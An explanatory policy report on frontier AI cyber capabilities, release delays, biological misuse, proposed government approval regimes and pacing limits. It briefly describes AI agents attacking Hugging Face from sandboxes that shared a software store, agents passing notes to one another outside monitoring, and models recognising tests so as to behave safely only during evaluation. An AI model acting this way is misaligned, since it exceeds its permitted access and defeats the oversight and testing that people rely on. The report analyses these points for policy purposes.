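The July results showed how cheap such research had become. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a better attack on HAWK, which experts had already studied for more than two years. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents improved the best known attack on one use of 1,024-bit RSA by a factor of 1,600, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained safe.

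Anthropic's disclosure of 30 November concerned lattices, many-dimensional grids of points that pose problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Its new method would run on a quantum computer, and its running time grows more slowly with key length than that of earlier methods. But it is dramatically slower than they are at the key lengths in use and overtakes them only at far longer ones, according to the announcement reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. An IBM cryptographer explains in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of the two standards. Anthropic still said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the regular kind both standards use. Three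 companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that each had found weaknesses in cryptography already protecting the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026).

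Anyone who confuses the two disclosures may draw the wrong practical conclusion. The lattice result could be taken as a reason to distrust the new standards and delay adopting them, whereas the December findings are a reason to adopt them faster. Cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers still recommended continuing the switch, if possible by combining methods that rest on different mathematics.

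On 2 December the National Security Agency called the new discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other agencies it denied an "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both statements can be true if few people can exploit the weaknesses now but many could later. The agencies expect criminals and American adversaries to obtain such AI capabilities, The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports. Spies also collect encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, and upgrading the encryption later cannot protect data they have already copied.

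### Who pays for an attack

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. A developer and its customer both gain from access to a powerful model, but the owner of an old web server may be harmed by its misuse without ever having used AI. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Their patients and customers have no say in when a model is released.

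Suppose an early release earns the developer a profit *B*, brings everyone else benefits worth *S* and causes expected damage *H*, of which the developer must pay a share *k*. The developer gains if *B* exceeds *kH*, but society as a whole gains only if *B* + *S* exceeds *H*. With invented figures of $300 million for *B*, $500 million for *S*, $2 billion for *H* and 5% for *k*, the developer gains $200 million while society as a whole loses $1.2 billion.

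The share *k* is probably small for cyberattacks. The attacker broke the law, the software company wrote the flawed code and the victim may have ignored an update, so a court could blame several other parties before the developer. It may also be difficult to find out which model an attacker used.

But *S* can be large too, and developers don't capture all of it. If a model repairs flaws in free software, everyone who runs that software benefits, mostly without paying the developer. A company could therefore release a model later, or to fewer people, than would be best for society. The externality argument shows that a developer's interests can differ from the public's in either direction. This gives the public a claim to influence the decision but does not show that every model should be delayed.

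Developers also limit access to their models without a legal order. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks was a primary reason for its limited release. In September OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and decided to offer its strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So reputation and conscience, or perhaps fear of regulation, restrain companies to some extent.

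A limited release still lets a private company decide who gets protection first. In April, a large software company inside Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to search its products for vulnerabilities, while a small hospital outside it had to rely on its suppliers. Anthropic may have chosen its partners well, but those left out could not appeal. This objection is more about the company's authority than about safety, so it applies even if no attack follows.

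### The case for giving defenders the models

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it to repair software. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at fixing them. They compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed programs random data to make them fail. Fuzzers are now a standard defence, though security experts once worried that these tools would help attackers. Anthropic expects powerful models to favour defenders eventually, because developers can check code before anyone runs it.

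Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can usually see all of their own source code, while an attacker has to find a flaw they missed. Once they fix a flaw and everyone installs the update, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw. But Anthropic acknowledges that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if companies release models carelessly.

Most of the delay comes after a flaw is found, when someone has to confirm it, write a fix, test it and distribute it, and every user has to install it. An attacker can skip most of these steps. As of April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, partly because Anthropic had human experts check the most serious reports before sending them out. Faster discovery adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws unless repair also speeds up.

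Security fixes can even help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, and programmers can publish a fix there before users receive the update. Comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of studies by a research group that tracks AI progress, reported an experiment with such fixes. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

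The defenders' case for access is therefore strong against a permanent ban and weaker against a temporary restriction. A government that kept a model from everyone would leave existing flaws in place for attackers to find. If it let defenders use the model first, they could fix some of them. How much this would help depends on how soon attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere.

### What a six-month delay buys

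Account bans and monitoring do not work against attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The four-month figure came from separate hacking tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks, where AISI had fewer tests.

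Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on 1 January and a government delays its public release until 1 July. Without the delay, criminals could try to misuse the model from January, subject to the developer's safeguards. The delay would prevent general access to that level of hacking ability for six months. But if open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, an uncontrolled open-weight model of equal ability would appear in July or early August with or without the delay.

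If open-weight models lag *L* months behind, delaying a model's release by *D* months gains *D* or *L* months, whichever is smaller. With a four-month lag, a six-month delay gains only four months. On Epoch AI's estimate, a one-year delay gains no more than seven months. This calculation assumes that open-weight developers progress independently. If they train on a released model's answers, delaying its release would slow them too and gain more time.

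How much a six-month delay would help defenders depends on what they have to repair. Anthropic's rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, so a flaw reported on the first day of the delay would reach that deadline with nearly seven weeks left for users to install the repair. That schedule is realistic for a well-maintained browser, but it does little for hundreds of thousands of old PHP servers, and six months is too short for most organisations to replace their cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, but the NCSC's timetable gives organisations until 2031 for their most urgent systems and 2035 for the rest.

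Frontier models also improve during the delay. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the firm Lyptus Research that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, it would roughly double during a six-month delay. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 2.4 times. Defenders could keep that lead if they had early access to each new model, but would lose most of it if they had to wait for public release.

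All of this assumes that open-weight developers keep publishing their strongest hacking models. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a partial alternative in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about hacking from two stages of training but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability.

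The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the ability survived. Kimi's predecessor had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The removal therefore reduced the new model's improvement by about a sixth, from 57.5 percentage points to 48. This fits Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, which became skilled at hacking through general progress in programming and reasoning, without being trained specifically for it. A developer can't remove all of that skill without making the model worse at ordinary work, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing material back in.

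A six-month delay for a closed model is worthwhile if defenders can use the model in the meantime and open-weight models are that far behind. It is a poor way to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently, because that would also require controls on open-weight developers in other countries, which one government cannot impose alone.

### Biological misuse

Developers also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for known types of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for new types. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give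 advance warning of a sudden jump in ability (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

Direct evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work is less alarming but older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and because it tested models from mid-2025, it reveals little about what a novice could do with the much stronger models of late 2026. It suggests that advice alone may not be enough when the work requires practical skill. That obstacle does not apply to a cyberattack, because the model can carry out the steps itself.

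Open-weight models limit what a delay can achieve here as well. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, another Z.ai model, biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A six-month delay may also help less than it would in cybersecurity, since vaccines and disease surveillance usually take longer to put in place than a software update.

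## Government approval before a model is trained or released

Companies cannot sell a new airliner or medicine until a regulator has approved it. Prior approval would apply the same principle to frontier models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the US Federal Aviation Administration as his example and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. Anthropic had previously supported disclosure rules as a first step because, according to Amodei, nobody knew exactly in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them.

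Several other American proposals appeared that summer. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June, and Hassabis described an industry-funded standards body in July. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June and a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Congress had passed none of these by early December, and only some of them would require approval in the strict sense.

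### The steps of an approval system

The law first has to define which models it covers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside Amodei's essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would cover any model that reaches set scores on a group of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, regardless of the developer's size.

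The proposals differ on who should test the model. Under Anthropic's scheme, the developer tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator with access to the company's most capable models and unredacted reports then publishes its own assessment of the risk. OpenAI's blueprint would give the main test to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, according to Khan's (2026) clause-by-clause analysis, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

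The proposals set different standards for testers to apply. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would ask whether a significant risk of catastrophe remains after safeguards. A hypothetical model that would bring $10 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage would pass the first test, because its expected damage is $5 billion. An evaluator applying the second test could reasonably consider a 1% chance of such a disaster significant and fail the model.

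Much depends on what happens if the authority makes no decision. Once Hassabis's scheme became compulsory, a frontier model would have to pass before deployment in the US market, so a slow authority would delay every release. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) also calls for licences, but it would treat a submitted audit as approved after a set time, as in American merger review. OpenAI's test would be compulsory, but Khan points out that CAISI could not block a release and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register each year but not to seek permission for each model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, even if the model was already on sale.

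The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeal procedure. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order would expire by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal. Except for constitutional claims, the developer could challenge only a final order in court, so it could lose six weeks before a judge considered the case. Anthropic suggests an alternative in which the agency has to sue before it can impose anything. That protects developers better but is slower in an emergency, so Anthropic would allow temporary measures that end unless a court upholds them.

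| Proposal | Models or developers covered | Who tests | Standard | Who can block or recall | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic, June | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Developer, then an independent evaluator | No significant risk of catastrophe in four areas after safeguards | A federal agency; Amodei's November outline adds power over training | Fast court review, or the agency must sue first |
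| Hassabis, July | Any model above set benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country | Standards body with federal agencies and national laboratories | Passing the body's regularly updated tests | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails stays out of the US market | None described |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Frontier developers, with no exact threshold | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | "Severe risk", left undefined | CAISI cannot block a release | No veto to appeal against |
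| Great American AI Act draft, June | Over 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in yearly revenue; more duties above $500 million | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Attorneys general can seek fines and court orders for breaking the disclosure rules | Developer defends itself in court |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; continuing assessment by verifiers above $5 billion and $10 billion | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Hearing, then federal court |

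The power to recall a model works well when the model runs on computers the developer controls. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions and bind anyone who knowingly acted together with the developer, but it could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model. An authority that wants to prevent misuse of such a model therefore has to decide whether to allow its release before the developer publishes the weights.

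### Release, training and internal use

A check at release deals with much of the danger of misuse. The Observer opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes one modelled on drug approval, in which laboratories could experiment freely but would have to evaluate a model thoroughly before making it broadly available. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a similar distinction from Musk, who thought in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

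Neither Hassabis's 30-day review nor OpenAI's proposed evaluation would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Both would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the other agents. But a regulator might well have tested that model as customers use it, with its filters on, and OpenAI had switched those filters off in July.

Anthropic's framework would have done somewhat better, because it would require developers to report every six months on the risks of their models, including internal ones that are substantially riskier than those they sell. But its penalties concern "deployment", and it is unclear whether that includes use inside the company. An agency would at least have some indirect power, because it could stop developers from deploying new models until they supplied any missing report.

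The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development and internal use, but its emergency power might not have stopped the attack either. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control once they had good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The damage was also far below $1 billion, so the Secretary would have had to show that the agents might soon do something much worse.

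The bill's routine assessments would probably have been more useful. A licensed assessor would examine the largest developers' internal use of models at least every six months, with access to staff, systems and records. An outsider who asked about the agents' notes to one another, or about the alert in June, might have recognised the problem that OpenAI's own staff missed.

Amodei's June essay concerned deployment, but by November he wanted the government to be able to block training as well, VandeHei and Allen report. A regulator cannot test a model before it is trained, so it would have to judge the developer's plans. It could ask how the developer will isolate its agents, whether monitoring will run throughout, how the developer will protect the weights and what would make it stop. In OpenAI's case, truthful answers would have revealed that the supposedly separate sandboxes shared a software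 store and that the company's existing monitoring system was not running on the tests.

Requiring approval for training is more burdensome, however. A model's abilities emerge during training, so a permit at the start would need further checks along the way. Developers also produce many intermediate versions, and requiring approval for each one would slow ordinary research, including safety research. A more practical rule would require approval at a few points, such as the start of a very large training run and when agents inside the company can first use a new model with software tools.

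### The effect on smaller rivals

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would come to serve the large companies they regulate. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, made a similar objection when the White House was considering review before release. Its spokesman said such a system would raise barriers to entry and concentrate power, according to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

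The economics behind this objection are sound. If testing, audits and legal work cost every covered developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. A large company can also earn money from its existing products during a 30-day review, while a start-up whose only product is under review has to pay its staff without any sales.

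Rules modelled on what large companies already do could favour them further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state bills had failed and that more modest ones mirroring industry practice had become law. Established developers have already paid for much of what such a law requires, while newcomers have to start from scratch. Large companies would have this advantage whether or not they ask for regulation out of self-interest.

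Supporters of approval reply that the rules can exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would exempt the business with $50 million in revenue unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, in which case $20 million would be less than 2% of its research budget. For a company at the framework's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same cost would be 4% of revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require continuing outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $1.7 billion a year. For them, $20 million would be at most about 1.2% of average annual revenue.

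Such thresholds address most of Sacks' objection, but not his warning that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The FRONTIER Act's basic duties, to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents, have no revenue threshold. The bill's measure of a model's computing power also includes the original training as well as later changes. A small company that adapted a very large open-weight model might therefore have to comply, depending on how regulators read the definition. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing power the company itself used.

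Khan compares the audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Exemptions protect companies too small to threaten the leaders, but a company about to cross the threshold and lose its exemption may be their most serious new competitor. Congress could raise the requirements gradually or pay for a company's first tests. Khan notes that the effect of OpenAI's plan depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, neither of which OpenAI specified.

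Exempting small companies also leaves out small but dangerous models. Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a developer can give away a powerful model and earn almost nothing. Computing power is a better measure but becomes less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The bill's emergency power does apply to developers of any size whose models exceed that figure.

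Hassabis's benchmarks would cover a dangerous model even if it cost little to train. But someone has to run the benchmarks to find out whether a model is covered, and a developer could avoid scrutiny by training its model to score just below the threshold. A start-up that built an exceptional model would also face the same review as Google. A government that wants to include such models without driving out their developers would probably have to pay for the testing itself.

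### Regulators' expertise and the limits of tests

Amodei himself raises the objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, doubts that the Trump administration can soon produce a good safety standard, partly because it has too few technical experts. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he cites reports that most CAISI staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Claude Mythos was announced, and could not communicate with other agencies.

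These are reasons to doubt CAISI as it is now, but a public body can acquire the necessary skills. Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated networks and published its own results. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the House discussion draft, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it hire specialists outside the usual civil-service rules. Khan adds that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

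Some tests do not exist yet, and money does not solve that problem. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop one later. Legal definitions also take time. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident. The scope of the EU's reporting duty is also uncertain, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that this may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026.

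These delays matter more if Congress removes state laws first. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and outside assessments would start only after the government had licensed the assessors, so the largest developers could for a time face fewer binding duties than before. Amodei's November essay avoids this by treating federal law mainly as a minimum that states could exceed, according to the passages that thezvi quotes.

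Even an established test can miss a danger. In a hypothetical set of 200 models, 10 are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of those but also wrongly fails 19 of the 190 safe ones. The test would cut the dangerous share of released models from 5% to about 1.2% (2 of the 173 that pass), but 19 of the 27 rejected models would be safe. If some dangerous models detected the test and behaved safely during it, so that it caught only 2 of the 10, the dangerous share of released models would be about 4.5%, close to the 5% expected without a test.

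Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as two of Anthropic's newer models did in the company's hacking task. Developers can also prepare a model for questions they have seen. Hassabis therefore wants the standards body to write secret tests and replace outdated ones, perhaps every three months at first.

A fixed list of tests can draw attention away from the real danger. Amodei writes that in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. He concludes that laws should be written carefully and limited to dangers that have already begun to appear. The risk of missing dangers is also a reason to let the authority act after it has approved a model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank proposal for compulsory testing, would continue evaluations after release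 and make every decision to block or release a model temporary and reversible. It would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to the model before others.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out Amodei's five principles for legislation, the first two of which are risk assessment requirements, and testing and auditing. Mowshowitz supports both in his newsletter thezvi but doubts they would have much force. He argues that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and that Anthropic already has one safety document for California and another for its real decisions. The advocacy group ARI (2026) would limit this problem by holding every developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards, so that auditors would not check a company only against its own promises.

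### The independence of the testers

Hassabis would model the AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Industry would also provide most of the AI body's funding, because Hassabis thinks it would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted it running before the end of the year.

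Executives of companies that Hassabis's proposed body would oversee welcomed the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). Industry funding would make the body easier to set up but could also make it reluctant to fail a model from one of its main funders. A compulsory levy, set by law and paid whatever the test results, would reduce that risk. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, whereas Amodei wants a federal agency with power to block releases from the start, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

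Private assessors have a similar conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer, and suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose from a list of licensed assessors, who could lose their licences if they approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would shield assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That might attract assessors to risky work, but it would remove one of their usual reasons to be careful.

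ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that private assessors can never replace the government's own authority to act. This is persuasive for catastrophic risks, because somebody must be able to stop a dangerous model if an assessor makes a mistake. However, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that any approval system will become a political tool, and prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. For example, officials could delay a model from a company that had criticised the president and rush the approval of one from his supporters.

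These proposals include provisions meant to limit such abuse. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluation that found a significant risk, and not on its own assessment of risk. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Such a rule would matter in practice, since ARI wrote in August that the administration was already regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

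Strict limits on officials can also make the power hard to use when it is needed. Anthropic later circulated its own variation on the FRONTIER Act, and the draft bill leaked. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objected that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of an "imminent" catastrophe raises the same difficulty, because officials may have good evidence that a model is dangerous but be unable to show that disaster is close.

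## Legal limits on the speed and level of AI progress

An approval authority judges models one at a time, so AI could still advance as fast as developers can build models that pass. Amodei and Altman both also want a limit on how fast capability grows or how far it may advance before safety work catches up.

If a developer finished a new model on 1 March, a pause would prevent it from training a more capable one until the pause ended. A 90-day waiting period between generations would let it sell the new model and start work on the next, but it could not use the new model to help build the next until 30 May. A ceiling on capability would let it work at any speed until a model reached the ceiling, when it would have to stop until it met some condition. A government that wanted to pace development rather than pause it could use waiting periods, ceilings or both.

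A waiting period would eventually allow AI of any capability unless the law also set a capability ceiling. With only a ceiling, developers could reach it quickly, perhaps before anyone had prepared for the models just below it.

### Amodei's September plan and November proposal

Amodei's plan, published in September, has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give embedded outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps can overlap, but the later ones depend on the evaluators, because without them a company could not tell whether its rivals were slowing down.

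In November, Anthropic's CEO added figures to his proposals for regulation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Under a separate pacing principle, the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

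Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security work once the company considers it safe to use internally. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Separately, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January.

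### How a wait changes yearly progress

The effect of a waiting period depends on how long each model generation takes without one. The table shows the largest effect the rule could have on the number of generations a year, which would occur if all work on the next model stopped during the wait.

| Wait | If a generation takes four months | If a generation takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.0 |
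| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait cuts the yearly number by 43% in the slower case and by 75% in the faster one. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development, which Amodei fears.

Work would not stop, because the rule covers only the new model and researchers could keep using older ones. Suppose each model does the work 1.25 times as fast as its predecessor. A generation that takes four months with the newest model would take five with the previous one. During a 90-day wait, researchers could do three-fifths of the work with the older model, then finish the rest in 1.6 months with the new one. The generation would take 4.6 months instead of four, and the number of generations per year would fall only from 3 to 2.6. If a generation took one month, the same wait would leave researchers working mostly with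 a model two releases behind the newest. Each generation would then take about a month and a half, so they would still produce nearly eight a year.

The wait does limit how quickly the gains can compound. However fast the research goes, no model can help build a successor until 90 days after its own completion, so there can be only about four successive models a year in which each helps build the next. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, there could be 26.

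After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If each generation of models took four months and all work stopped for 90 days, a doubled pace would fall to about 1.15 times the old pace. If researchers kept working with older models during the stoppage, it would be about 1.7 times.

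Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic supports Yoon as long as a generation takes several months. A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps that are each too small to meet the definition of a large gain in capability, unless the law measured the total gain since the last wait.

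### OpenAI's ceiling and the use of perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's appeal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue that superintelligence would need limits even if alignment succeeded perfectly, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise through successive thresholds as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models.

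Altman and Brockman think the most promising basis for these thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model works through a passage it did not see in training, and at each point it gives a probability to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually comes next. If it gives the *n* tokens of the passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

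perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

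OpenAI publishes the average itself, called the log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither the limit nor a date.

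Perplexity has practical advantages as a legal trigger. Developers can measure it repeatedly during pretraining, and so could stop a run before the model crossed a limit. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to computing power for this reason.

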